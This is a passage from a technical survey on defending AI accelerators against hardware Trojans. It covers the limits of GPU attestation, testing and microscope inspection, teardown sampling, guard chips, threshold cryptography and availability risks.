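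A third approach accepts that a Trojan may be present and adds spare circuits to outvote it. In *Towards Hardware Trojan Resilient Convolutional Neural Network Accelerators*, Sun, Halak and Kazmierski (2025) tried to do this with fewer spare circuits by protecting only the most vulnerable parts. They designed accelerators for three small image-recognition networks and inserted a Trojan into one processing element (a small circuit that repeats one type of calculation) at a time. A Trojan in the last layer, which picks the answer, made every traffic-sign classification wrong. Without an active Trojan, the networks were wrong 4 to 9 percent of the time.

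They then compared two defenses:

| | Triplicated elements | Rotating check |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Three copies of each vulnerable element vote on every result | Two extra elements repeat the work of one element at a time, and a spare replaces it if it is outvoted |
| Additional chip area | 6–10% | About 0.3% |
| Reaction time | Immediate | Up to 148 clock cycles for one round of checks |
| Errors when the Trojan is in the best remaining place | 9–14% | 5–14% |

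Sun and colleagues put the overhead of protecting every element at 99 percent, which seems too low because triplicating a circuit adds two copies, or about 200 percent. Even so, selective protection may save less than it appears to. They left the multipliers, which take up most of the chip, unprotected because Trojans there did little harm, but those Trojans only made the multipliers less precise. A Trojan that replaced the products with arbitrary numbers could do far more damage, and protecting the multipliers would add much more overhead. The rotating check could also miss a Trojan that acts for only a few cycles, because the Trojan could finish before the check reaches it.

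Both defenses also assume that the attacker can alter only one element. To outvote k corrupted copies, a designer needs 2k + 1 copies. Extra copies don't help if the Trojan is in the element's source code, because the design software then reproduces it in every copy. Sun and colleagues exclude attacks on the source code and recommend buying circuit blocks only from trustworthy companies. They also acknowledge that voting does little against a Trojan that leaks data, because the results remain correct.

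### How GPU confidential computing works

Confidential computing is the only substantial protection a GPU buyer can switch on, and its security depends on a secret stored inside the chip.

During manufacturing, the maker gives each accelerator its own secret key, for example by burning it into tiny fuses. The maker also issues a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature comes from a genuine device. When the accelerator starts up, it computes hashes (short digital fingerprints) of its firmware and signs them with its key. This signed statement about the chip's identity and the code it runs is called an attestation.

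The owner of a model can refuse to release the weights until a valid attestation arrives. In the reference design in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the weights are stored in encrypted form, and a separate key service holds the key to decrypt them. The exchange has four steps:

1. The protected program creates a temporary pair of keys and puts the public one into the attestation.
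2. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with the values it expects.
3. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only the protected program can decrypt it.
4. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area and loads the model.

The protected area can be on the accelerator alone, in which case the host passes on data that it can't read. Alternatively, a protected program on the host processor decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them before sending them to the accelerator. Users' prompts can travel the same way. In both versions, the accelerator ends up with the weights and prompts in plaintext.

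Encryption and attestation work well against a curious administrator or a hacker who has taken over the host, because neither can read the encrypted data or produce a valid attestation for altered firmware. They do not stop a Trojan in the accelerator's circuitry. The attestation's hashes describe the firmware, which the Trojan leaves unchanged, so the accelerator computes the right hashes, signs them with its genuine key and receives the weights. The attestation is accurate, since the device is authentic and runs the approved code, but it contains no information about extra circuits.

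A Trojan could also falsify the attestation itself, for example by reporting the approved hashes while the chip runs other firmware, or by leaking the signing key. The buyer could not detect this independently, because the accelerator both takes the measurements and signs them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that the service provider must guarantee that this part of the hardware is uncompromised and measures correctly, but a cloud company that buys its GPUs from NVIDIA can hardly guarantee this. They also list an attack on a vendor's supply chain, with flaws deliberately planted in the accelerator, among the risks of the whole approach. Guo and Tomlinson recommend a hardware root of trust, the component that holds the keys and checks the firmware, as a defense against hardware and firmware attacks, but they define it as "inherently trusted".

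### What the makers promise

Chipmakers do not claim to protect customers from a malicious chip. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* promises that people with privileged access to the infrastructure, such as administrators and data-center staff, should not be able to see weights, keys or decrypted memory through normal platform control. This promise does not cover side channels (leaks through signals such as timing and power use), physical attacks or denial of service. The document also lists seven parties, from the model's provider to the end user, and what each is trusted with. The list omits the GPU's designer and the foundry that made it, although the whole scheme depends on both.

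The industry's common definition is similar. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) describes the aim as making it impractical for whoever owns, operates or has hacked a machine to reach protected data. The consortium includes basic supply-chain attacks, such as adding a debugging port to a protected chip. But a technology that relies on the chip's own measurements can't detect a capable attacker's changes to the circuits that make them. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) mentions extending the threat model to tampering in the chipmaker's supply chain, but considers this unlikely because it would require new hardware designs. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, concludes more generally that confidential computing alone is not enough to secure an entire system.

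Improvements to the technology mostly reduce how far customers have to trust the host. Thiergart and colleagues criticize Blackwell because its memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected area of the host processor. They point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator controls its own memory and customers no longer have to trust the host processor. This protects better against a hacked host, but it makes security depend even more on the accelerator, so a Trojan there would face fewer independent checks.

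NVIDIA's newest generation goes further. The Vera Rubin NVL72, which the company announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among the 72 GPUs and 36 host processors in a rack, according to VentureBeat. VentureBeat argues that customers can now verify their security cryptographically instead of relying on a contract with the cloud provider. This removes the need to trust the cloud provider, but customers must still trust NVIDIA because the certificates lead back to it. Many also struggle with the verification. In a survey by the consortium and the research firm IDC, 84 percent of respondents reported problems with validating attestations.

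Encryption between GPUs makes it harder for a defender who suspects the chip to inspect its traffic. A monitoring device on an unencrypted link could in principle compare the traffic with what the model should be sending. If the link is encrypted and the keys are in the GPUs, the device can measure only the amount and timing of the traffic, and stolen weights look the same as legitimate data.

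## What testing and inspection can find

A buyer who does not want to rely on a chip's own attestation can run the chip on test inputs, measure its power use and emissions, or take it apart and photograph the circuits. All of these methods have found Trojans in experiments. They work best when the tester has the design files or a Trojan-free chip for comparison, and the buyer of an accelerator has neither.

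### Functional tests

In a functional test, engineers feed inputs to the chip and compare its outputs with the correct results. The test exposes a Trojan only if one of the inputs triggers it. If the trigger is one particular value of k bits, a random input matches it with probability 1/2^k, so a tester needs 2^k attempts on average. At a billion attempts per second, as in the earlier example of the adder, this would take:

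| Length of trigger | Average time to hit it |
|---|---|
| 24 bits | 0.017 seconds |
| 40 bits | 18 minutes |
| 64 bits | 585 years |
| 128 bits | about 10^22 years |

The last row shows a standard case in research. *Design for Assurance* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a benchmark in which an encryption circuit leaks its key when it receives one particular 128-bit input.

Testing more chips in parallel is of limited help. If every chip carries the same Trojan, a buyer who tests a thousand at once would find a 64-bit trigger in about seven months. But the attacker can lengthen the trigger to 80 bits with a few more gates, which would raise the search time to about 38,000 years.

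Some triggers do not depend on a single input. A Trojan triggered by two particular 64-bit numbers in a row is as hard to hit as one with a 128-bit trigger, even if the test includes each number separately. A Trojan set to activate on a certain date can count clock cycles. On a chip that runs at one gigahertz, a 55-bit counter takes more than a year to fill, and few buyers would test a chip for that long before using it. A temperature trigger might respond only to the heat of a fully loaded rack. Testers can vary the temperature, but they would have to repeat their other tests at each setting.

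Hu and colleagues also describe triggers that no ordinary input can set off. Some combinations of signals never occur in a working circuit, for example because two wires can't both carry a 1. An attacker can use such a combination as the trigger and later force it by running the chip fast enough to cause errors.

Even a test that triggers the Trojan may miss it. If the payload leaks data, every output can still be correct.

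Tests can target likely Trojan triggers instead of relying on random inputs. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this for off-the-shelf processors whose design files the tester doesn't have. The researchers identified signals that rarely change in an open-source processor, since an attacker would probably build a trigger from these. A language model then wrote programs to make them change. The researchers ran the programs on a second processor with the same instruction set, treating it as a black box, and reached 253 of its 304 rarest events (83 percent). On a third processor with a similar instruction set, they reached 86 of 101.

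These figures are counts of rare events reached, not Trojans found, and they probably don't apply to accelerators. All three processors were small open-source designs, and NVIDIA has published no comparable design for its data-center GPUs. The method also treats a group of wires as rare only if its value seldom changes. The wires that carry numbers into a matrix multiplication change constantly, so the programs would not target a Trojan triggered by one particular number there.

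### Power, timing and electromagnetic fingerprints

A dormant Trojan still contains transistors that draw a little current and may delay nearby signals. In side-channel analysis, engineers try to detect these effects by measuring a chip's power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions. In the classic method, they compare these measurements with those from a golden reference, a chip trusted to be free of Trojans, and reject any chip that differs too much.

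No two chips are exactly alike, because small irregularities in manufacturing make one slightly faster than the next or make it use slightly more power. This process variation can hide a small Trojan even from a tester who has clean chips to compare against, according to *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022). In *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues put the detection limit at Trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the whole design. Even at the 10,000 figure, a Trojan of about 20 million transistors would go undetected in a Blackwell GPU, which has 208 billion. Measurements have improved since 2015, but a useful Trojan may need only a few thousand transistors.

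Senevirathne, Vishwakarma and Rezaei (2026), in *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations*, trained a neural network on power measurements from a clean circuit to predict each measurement from the previous 50. Large prediction errors suggest a Trojan. To imitate dormant Trojans of different sizes, the researchers added random noise to clean measurements. They detected deviations of 5 percent of peak power with 92 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to 80 percent for 3 percent deviations and to 56 percent for 1 percent deviations, not much better than chance. A real Trojan may leave a more regular pattern than noise and so be easier to recognize. However, 3 percent of a Blackwell GPU's power is the average draw of about six billion transistors, and a dormant Trojan would use far less.

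The method also needs clean chips for training. In principle, a laboratory can record the fingerprints of a few chips and then take the chips apart to check them against the layout. If they match, their fingerprints can serve as the golden reference for the rest of the batch. But the vendor keeps the layout secret.

Testers can avoid the need for a golden reference by comparing a chip with itself, for example by measuring two regions that should behave identically. This also cancels out much of the variation between chips. Accelerators seem well suited to this method because they contain many copies of the same core. However, the comparison could miss a Trojan in the core's design, since every copy would contain it.

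Testers can also look for a change in behavior over time. In *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) recorded electromagnetic emissions from an encryption circuit on an FPGA while it processed 1,000 inputs. Their software sorted the recordings into groups with similar patterns. The clean circuit produced one group, and each of four circuits with a Trojan produced two, because the emissions changed when the Trojan became active.

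This works only if the Trojan is active fairly often during the measurement. The software reports a Trojan only if at least 20 percent of recordings look abnormal. One of the four Trojans was active for just 106 of the 1,000 inputs, yet the software put 21 percent of recordings in the abnormal group. About half of these were apparently false alarms, and without them the share would have been below the threshold. The method might also mistake ordinary work for a Trojan. An accelerator behaves differently when it reads a prompt than when it generates an answer, so recordings from a clean one could easily fall into two groups.

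### Electron-microscope images

Microscopy can find a Trojan that never activates, but the process destroys the chip. A laboratory removes the packaging, grinds and etches the chip until the lowest layers are visible, and photographs them with a scanning electron microscope. Software then compares the photographs with the layout, usually by standard cell. Standard cells are small ready-made circuits that designers combine to build the chip's logic.

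The best-known trial is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 study by Endres Puschner and colleagues. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, one of the researchers had earlier designed chips in four generations of manufacturing technology, from 90 to 28 nanometers, so the group had both the chips and their design files. They could not add Trojans to finished chips, so he altered the design files. His colleagues then searched for mismatches between the chips and the files without knowing what or where they were.

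The inspection found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all on the 28-nanometer chip. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or about one in 3,000. This is manageable on a small research chip, but a chip with a billion cells would produce about 330,000 false alarms at the same rate, and a large GPU probably has several billion cells.

The researchers thought that a cleaner laboratory and a better microscope would improve the results on the smallest chip, where a speck of dust can cover a whole row of cells. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), three of whom were among the original researchers, tested whether the problem was poor image quality or cells that look alike.

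To separate the two explanations, the researchers removed as much noise from the images as they could. In the photographs, each cell's vias, or vertical connections, appear as bright dots. For each type of cell, the researchers lined up up to 50 examples and kept only the dots that appeared in most of them. They then compared every pair of cells that had the same width but different functions. The similarity score is the share of dots that match. If 12 of the 16 dots in two cells line up, the score is 0.75, and a score of 1 means the patterns are identical.

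The average score was 0.35 to 0.37 in the three older libraries and 0.5 in the 28-nanometer one. Most of the pairs with identical patterns were opposites, such as a buffer, which repeats its input, and an inverter, which reverses it. Dorschel and colleagues also used their scores to search for the original study's 24 cell swaps, six on each chip:

| Chip | Swaps missed in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Swaps missed in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 | Pairs with identical patterns |
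|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0 | 136 | 0 | 30 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 0 | 6 | 0 | over 5,000 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 0 | 11 | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 3 | 343 | 0 | 91 | 5 |

The new method found every swap, so better analysis does help. But the swaps in the original study were more or less random, and a skilled attacker would swap cells that look the same. When the researchers tested their method on the five identical-looking pairs in the 28-nanometer library, it missed most swaps.

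They then designed such a Trojan for Ibex, a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in a 28-nanometer version, or three in a 65-nanometer version, disabled the check that keeps ordinary programs out of protected memory, without moving any wires. The researchers did not manufacture the chips, but the earlier photographs show what nearly all of the cells would look like. The 65-nanometer Trojan may be easier to spot because no two cells in that library have exactly the same pattern. Neither Trojan has a trigger, so a test that tries to read protected memory would expose it immediately. A Trojan that stays dormant would require more swaps.

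Designers can prevent this attack by not using the cells that look alike. An attacker could still insert such a cell, but it would no longer resemble the one it replaced. Excluding nine types of cell from the 28-nanometer design increased its area by only 0.013 percent and its power use by 0.022 percent. A buyer cannot make this change or find out whether the vendor has made it.

Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in more advanced chips, because those chips have more regular cells. If they are right, accelerators made on 4- and 3-nanometer processes would be especially hard to inspect. But the evidence for this trend is thin, because they examined only one library per generation and the three older libraries had similar average scores.

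### Trojans that leave the layout unchanged

The comparison above assumes that the attacker swaps whole cells, but older research describes Trojans that are even harder to photograph. Chipmakers control how silicon conducts by adding traces of other elements, called dopants. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed that changing the dopants in a few transistors can fix their output at a constant value without changing the wiring or layout.

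Dubrova and colleagues describe a Trojan in a random number generator for encryption keys that reduced its unpredictability from 128 bits to 32, which leaves about four billion possibilities, few enough for a computer to search. The output still passed statistical tests for randomness. The chip also passed its built-in self-test, which compresses the circuit's responses into a 32-bit number and compares this with the expected one. Many different responses compress to the same number, so an attacker can simulate variants of the Trojan until one passes. Dubrova and colleagues propose choosing the test inputs only after manufacturing, so that the foundry can't prepare for them, but this requires changing the design.

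Some electron-microscope techniques can reveal dopant changes, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that covering a whole chip this way would be costly and difficult. Dubrova and colleagues cite an estimate that good images of the doped layer cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer.

Analog Trojans are hard to find for a different reason. The A2 Trojan, which researchers at the University of Michigan built into a real chip in 2016, stores a little electric charge whenever a certain wire switches. The charge leaks away during normal use, but unusually rapid switching builds up enough to activate the payload. Software that checks a design as a pattern of zeros and ones does not model this charge. The circuit is also so small that it hardly affects the chip's power use.

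X-rays may eventually make it possible to inspect a chip without destroying it. *An Ultra-Compact X-Ray Free-Electron Laser* (2020) describes ptychography, which reconstructs a three-dimensional image from the way X-rays scatter. By 2020 the technique had resolved details of 14.6 nanometers in a chip, and a Swiss group has since reached about 4 nanometers. However, the sharpest images cover samples only a few micrometers wide, and the method currently depends on a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. X-rays mainly show metal, so they would probably miss changed dopants. The inspector also still needs a layout to compare with the image.

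### Checking the design files

Reading the design is more direct than any of these physical methods. Engineers with access to the source code can search for circuits that are almost never active, simulate suspicious inputs, or use formal verification, which proves mathematically whether a circuit can violate a given rule. Hu and colleagues compared clean and infected versions of the encryption benchmark and found 17 blocks in the infected version whose outputs would almost never change. Random testing would not have found the Trojan's 128-bit trigger, but the circuit that checks for it was visible in the design.

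AI tools are making such checks easier. Saha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) built *VeriChat*, an assistant that answers questions about hardware security and runs verification software on a design file the user uploads. They tested it on part of an encryption circuit with a Trojan that leaks the key through a status light after three particular bytes arrive in order. VeriChat found seven memory elements that the circuit did not need, and its simulation of the trigger showed the leak. It then used formal verification to prove that the circuit could break a rule against leaking the key. Its first two attempts at the proof used badly chosen rules, which it corrected using the error messages.

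The demonstration was a fairly easy test. Each random input has a 1 in 2^24 chance of activating the Trojan, so fast random testing of a finished chip would activate it almost at once, although simulating a design is much slower. Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* points out that the researchers planted the Trojan themselves and that an unfamiliar one would be a harder test. An expert who reviewed the assistant's answers to 40 questions found that about one in eight of its factual claims was wrong. AI models have improved quickly, so later tools will probably do better.

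Buyers lack access to a chip's design files, and better AI doesn't solve that problem. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), an AI system examined part of NVDLA, an accelerator designed by NVIDIA. It sent 31 requests to the module that passes on configuration commands, and the module accepted all of them without checking whether the sender had permission. This is a possible weakness rather than a Trojan, and it matters only if the rest of the chip lets an untrusted sender reach the module. The test was possible because NVIDIA has made NVDLA's source code public, which it has not done for the GPUs it sells to data centers.

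Design checks can find a Trojan inserted by a rogue engineer or a supplier of licensed blocks, but not one that the foundry adds later. To check for both, a company that commissions its own chip also has to compare photographs of finished chips with the layout.

### Taking a sample apart

Even if a buyer obtained the layout, inspection by electron microscope destroys the chip, so the buyer could inspect only a sample and would have to infer the state of the rest. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) warns that a clever attacker may therefore alter only part of a batch.

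The formula for acceptance tests also applies to teardowns, but a teardown destroys the chip. If 1 percent of a large batch is altered, the buyer must tear down 299 chips to have 95 percent confidence of including at least one altered chip. At $30,000 per accelerator, the destroyed chips alone would cost about $9 million. If only one chip in a thousand is altered, the buyer needs 2,995 teardowns.

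These figures assume that a teardown always recognizes an altered chip. If a fraction f of the chips are altered and each teardown recognizes an altered chip with probability d, the chance of finding at least one in n teardowns is 1 − (1 − fd)^n. With d = 0.5 (the 2023 study found half of the swapped cells on the 28-nanometer chip), the buyer needs 598 teardowns instead of 299.

With a smaller order, the buyer tears down slightly fewer chips, but they make up a larger share of the order. In a shipment of 1,000 accelerators with ten altered ones, the buyer would have to destroy 258 to reach the same confidence. Finding no altered chips in that sample would not prove that the other 742 are safe, and a single altered chip may be enough to leak a model's weights.

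If a Trojan is in every chip, tearing down a single chip is enough to include it, but the inspector still has to recognize it. Comparing the chip with its layout can reveal a Trojan that the foundry added. If the Trojan was already in the vendor's design, the layout contains it too, and the comparison shows no difference. The inspector would then have to work out from the images what each circuit does and look for one with no legitimate purpose. Hu and colleagues estimate that reverse engineering a modern chip with billions of transistors may take years, by which time the buyer may have replaced the chip.

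## Treating the chip as an untrusted box

A buyer who can't find out what is inside an accelerator can still control what goes in and out. To treat the chip as an untrusted box, the buyer assumes it is malicious, draws a boundary around it and lists everything that crosses the boundary. The buyer then removes the crossings the service doesn't need and puts each remaining one under the control of a component small enough to verify.

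### What crosses the boundary

For an accelerator in a server, the list looks roughly like this:

| Crossing | Normal use | What a Trojan could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe bus | Weights, prompts and commands go in, tokens come out | Alter tokens, hide data in them, or read and write host memory |
| Links to other accelerators | Partial results | Pass on secrets or a trigger |
| Management wires | Temperature readings, resets, firmware updates | Attack the baseboard management controller and the network behind it |
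| Power and cooling | Electricity goes in, heat comes out | Send signals by varying the power use |
| Radio waves, sound, light | None | Transmit to a nearby receiver |
| Timing of answers | None | Encode data in short delays |

It is often easier to draw the boundary around the whole server than around the accelerator's own package, because the accelerator can access host memory directly. Servers can restrict which parts of that memory a device reaches, but the circuit that does this is usually in the host processor, which the buyer can't inspect either. With the boundary around the server, the host processor, network card and management controller are untrusted as well, and the main channels across it are a few network cables, the power supply and emissions from the case.

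### Why the guard can be simple, slow and old

The idea of concentrating security in one small component is older than research on hardware Trojans. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) required the mechanism that decides which programs may use which data to be tamper-proof, to check every access, and to be small enough to analyze and test completely. An operating system of the time with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions was already too large for that. Anderson was concerned with malicious users and assumed that the hardware worked properly, but the same requirements suit a component that guards a chip. For example, a guard on the PCIe bus achieves little if the accelerator can also send data through an unguarded management wire.

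A guard can be slow because an inference server's answers contain very little data. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and picks each token from about 131,000 possibilities. The accelerators perform roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations per token, but the token fits in 17 bits. If the server generates 100 tokens per second for each of 1,000 users, its answers total 1.7 million bits per second, which network hardware from the 1990s could handle.

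A guard of this kind controls where answers go, what format they have and how much data leaves, but it doesn't check whether they are correct. Checking correctness takes more work, though often less than computing the answer. For example, finding the prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, while confirming that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication.

In *Architectural Support for Containment-based Security* (2019), Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues designed a small chip, the Sentry, to contain an untrusted processor by acting as its only path to the outside world. While running a program, the processor sends the Sentry its intermediate results. If the processor reports that a + b = c and c × d = e, the Sentry can check both calculations at once because it has already been given c. The Sentry also uses cryptographic codes to detect altered memory, and it holds back each output until it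 has checked every step that led to that output.

The Sentry doesn't need the complicated circuits that make a modern processor fast. Its design has 3,543 lines of code, compared with 7,270 for a simple processor and 15,450 to 22,827 for three more advanced ones. In simulations, the Sentry slowed programs by about 15 percent when it ran at half the processor's clock speed, and by about 18 percent at a quarter of that speed.

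A buyer can't attach a Sentry to an off-the-shelf GPU, because the processor has to be modified to report its intermediate results. The amount of data would also be a problem, since a single processor core sent the Sentry 9.2 gigabytes per second on average and a GPU performs thousands of operations at once. Zhang and colleagues consider one Sentry per core infeasible even for processors with several cores. Checking every step therefore probably can't protect an AI server, although guarding its single exit can. The Sentry also doesn't guarantee availability or block covert channels, such as secrets encoded in power use or timing.

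The guard can come from an older factory because it doesn't have to match the accelerator's speed. In *Verifiable ASICs*, Wahby, Howald and colleagues (2016) designed a system in which a trusted chip from an older factory checks the work of a fast chip from an untrusted one. Their conditions apply to any guard. The untrusted chip may influence the trusted one only through a defined interface and must not be connected to anything else, which might require separate power supplies and shielding. The trusted chip may also need a kill switch in case the other one returns wrong answers or fails to cooperate.

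Older chips are also easier to inspect. In the 2023 microscope study, the researchers missed changes only on the newest chip. Whoever commissions a guard chip also has its layout, which this kind of inspection requires.

*A Trust-minimized Platform for Secure AI Accelerator Integration* (Pauls, Haas and Verma, 2025) applies the principle to AI accelerators inside a larger chip. A small communication unit next to each accelerator blocks every transfer the operating system has not approved. In the paper's example of a voice assistant, one accelerator turns speech into text and another interprets the command, and each receives only the data it needs. In a layout for a 22-nanometer process, the unit took up less than 10 percent of the accelerator's section of the chip. But the same foundry would make the accelerator and the communication unit and could tamper with both, so a buyer who distrusts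 the foundry needs a unit on a separate chip to block unapproved transfers.

### Why the three goals need different defenses

A defense of availability can act after an accelerator stops, because the operator can replace it and loses mostly time. A wrong answer does harm only when somebody acts on it, so there is time to check it first. A defense of confidentiality has to work before a secret leaks, because a leak can't be undone. A bank can replace a stolen password, but a stolen copy of a model's weights keeps working even after the company has trained a new model.

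Adding more chips helps with some goals and hurts another. Suppose three chips process the same requests, and each is compromised with probability p = 1 percent, independently of the others:

- **Availability:** All three chips stop only if all three are compromised, which has a probability of p³ = 0.0001 percent.
- **Integrity:** A vote among the three accepts a wrong result if at least two are compromised. The probability is 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.0298 percent.
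- **Confidentiality:** The secret is exposed if at least one compromised chip sees it. The probability is 1 − (1 − p)³ = 2.97 percent.

| | One chip | Three independent chips | Three chips with one shared design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every chip stops | 1% | 0.0001% | 1% |
| A wrong result gets through | 1% | 0.0298% | 1% |
| A compromised chip sees the secret | 1% | 2.97% | 1% |

Compared with a single chip, three independent ones are 10,000 times less likely to stop altogether and about 34 times less likely to let a wrong result through, but almost three times as likely to expose the secret. The 1 percent is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real figure. The calculation also assumes the worst case, in which all compromised chips activate their Trojans and produce the same wrong answer. It further assumes that one uncompromised chip can handle the whole workload.

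The last column shows common-mode compromise, in which several chips contain the same Trojan. If the Trojan is in a design that all three chips share, either all of them are compromised or none is, so every figure is 1 percent. For chips that are otherwise independent, even a 0.1 percent chance that a shared supplier has compromised all three raises the chance that all of them stop about a thousandfold, from 0.0001 to 0.1 percent. Wahby and colleagues warn that using two foundries provides no assurance if the foundries collude, and they consider collusion a distinct possibility because so few foundries can make advanced chips.

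### How Myst used redundancy to protect secrets

Redundancy can also protect a secret if no chip ever holds all of it. In *A Touch of Evil*, Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017) built Myst, a hardware security module (a device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them to decrypt or sign data). Myst contains 120 commercial smartcard chips in 40 groups of three, with each group's chips coming from different manufacturers. The chip that passes messages among them is also untrusted.

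Myst relies on threshold cryptography, which splits a key into shares. Splitting protects a stored key, but an ordinary algorithm needs the whole key, so a device would have to reassemble it before each use (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019, *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*). In threshold cryptography, each chip instead computes with its own share, and only the results are combined.

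Suppose the key is 17 and the task is to multiply it by 10. Three chips hold the shares 5, 4 and 8 and return 50, 40 and 80, which add up to 170. In this toy version, anyone could recover a share by dividing by 10. Myst instead uses points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but no one knows a practical way to recover that number from the result.

The private key is x = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and each chip knows only its own share. The public key is Y = xG, where G is a fixed public point. To encrypt a message m, the sender picks a random number r and computes C₁ = rG and C₂ = m + rY. Each chip returns −xᵢC₁, and the host computer adds the three results to C₂:

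m + rY − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)rG = m + rY − rY = m

The chips create the group's public key by adding their public shares, Yᵢ = xᵢG. A malicious third chip could wait for Y₁ and Y₂ and then send Y₃ = zG − Y₁ − Y₂, where z is a number it has chosen. The sum would be zG, so the chip would have the group's private key, z. To prevent this, the chips exchange hashes of their public shares before revealing the shares. If a chip then changes its share, the share no longer matches the hash.

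Decryption took 119 milliseconds and signing took 517. Adding chips to a group increased these times by less than 1 percent because the chips work in parallel. The signing time excludes a 169-millisecond preparatory step that Myst can perform in advance. Creating a key took 303 milliseconds longer with three chips than with one. The whole board managed 315 decryptions or 77 signatures per second. Although decryption and signing take only slightly longer with three chips, the three do the work of one, so an operator needs three times as many chips for the same output.

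The designer can also choose how many shares are needed to use the key. With the same 1 percent chance of compromise, the options for three chips are:

| Shares needed | Key exposed | Compromised chips can block its use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 (each chip has the whole key) | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.0298% | 0.0298% |
| 3 of 3 (Myst) | 0.0001% | 2.97% |

Mavroudis and colleagues chose the last option because chips that stop working are easier to detect and replace than chips that leak data undetected. The 40 groups provide spares when chips wear out, but not if a manufacturer is malicious, because every group contains one of that manufacturer's chips.

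Threshold cryptography has since moved toward standardization. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited researchers to submit designs, and NIST scheduled 24 preview talks for September and October 2026.

### Why neural networks do not split so easily

Myst can split its work because using a key mostly involves adding shares or multiplying them by numbers that every chip may know. In a neural network, the weights and the user's data may both be secret. If two chips hold shares of a weight, a₁ + a₂, and of an input, b₁ + b₂, the product is:

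(a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) = a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₂b₂

Neither chip can compute the two middle terms alone, because each term combines numbers from both chips.

Networks also contain steps other than sums and products, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU leaves 5 unchanged, but if 5 is split into the shares 8 and −3, applying ReLU to each share gives 8 + 0 = 8. The chips therefore have to exchange messages to get the right result, and a language model needs such steps in every layer for every token. Protocols for this exist, but they are far slower than ordinary inference.

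A network also contains far more secret data than a 128- or 256-bit key, which makes it harder to steal completely, as Lee and colleagues point out. But its size makes secret sharing more demanding, because with the method used in Myst each share would be as large as the model itself.

Splitting a large model across several accelerators, as operators already do, offers little protection because each chip holds its part in readable form and the chips normally have the same design.

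### Whether this only moves the trust elsewhere

The guard might contain a Trojan too, and every design in this section still has a trusted base. Myst needs at least one uncompromised chip in each group, correct software, and an operator who picks chips from separate supply chains. A hacked computer that is authorized to use Myst can have it sign false documents, although it can't extract the key. The Sentry blocks incorrect results but not the consequences of flaws in approved software. Pauls and colleagues' trusted base includes the accelerators in use, because their communication units limit what an accelerator can reach but don't check its results.

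The benefit is that the remaining trust is easier to justify. Engineers can read a few thousand lines of code and may be able to prove mathematically that the design follows its rules, which is infeasible for a whole GPU. The buyer can choose the guard's foundry and can afford to destroy samples. If a guard chip costs $10, the 299 teardowns from the earlier example destroy about $3,000 worth of chips instead of $9 million, excluding laboratory costs.

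A buyer can also place two guards from different suppliers in series, so that data leaves only if both allow it. If each guard has an independent 1 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that both are compromised is 0.01 percent. This again reduces availability, because either guard can cut the connection, and the chance that at least one is compromised is 1.99 percent.

These advantages disappear if the guard becomes too complicated. Every added protocol or function gives a malicious accelerator more to attack and makes the guard harder to verify. The guard also controls only the crossings on the buyer's list, so a radio signal or a forgotten maintenance port can bypass even a perfect guard.

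## Keeping the service available when chips stop working

A guard that controls what a malicious accelerator sends out can't keep the accelerator working. If a Trojan stops the chip, the operator needs other chips that can take over and won't stop at the same time for the same reason.

### Four ways to stop a chip

| Payload | What the operator sees | How fast it can spread |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent shutdown | The chip disappears from the host's list of devices, and restarting doesn't help | One chip at a time, or within minutes if other chips receive the same trigger |
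| Gradual slowdown | Answers are correct but take longer, and queues grow | Weeks or months |
| Stop at a set date | Many chips stop without warning | Seconds, if they all follow the same clock |
| Stop on a received signal | Many chips stop at a moment the attacker chooses | Seconds, for every chip the signal reaches |

A date and a signal are strictly speaking triggers, but each needs its own defenses.

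If a particular request triggers a permanent shutdown, ordinary recovery software could spread the failure to other chips. When an accelerator fails in the middle of a request, the software usually sends the request to another one. That chip would then shut down too, and the software would try a third. An operator can prevent this by allowing only one retry, on a different supplier's chip, and can keep a copy of the request for inspection.

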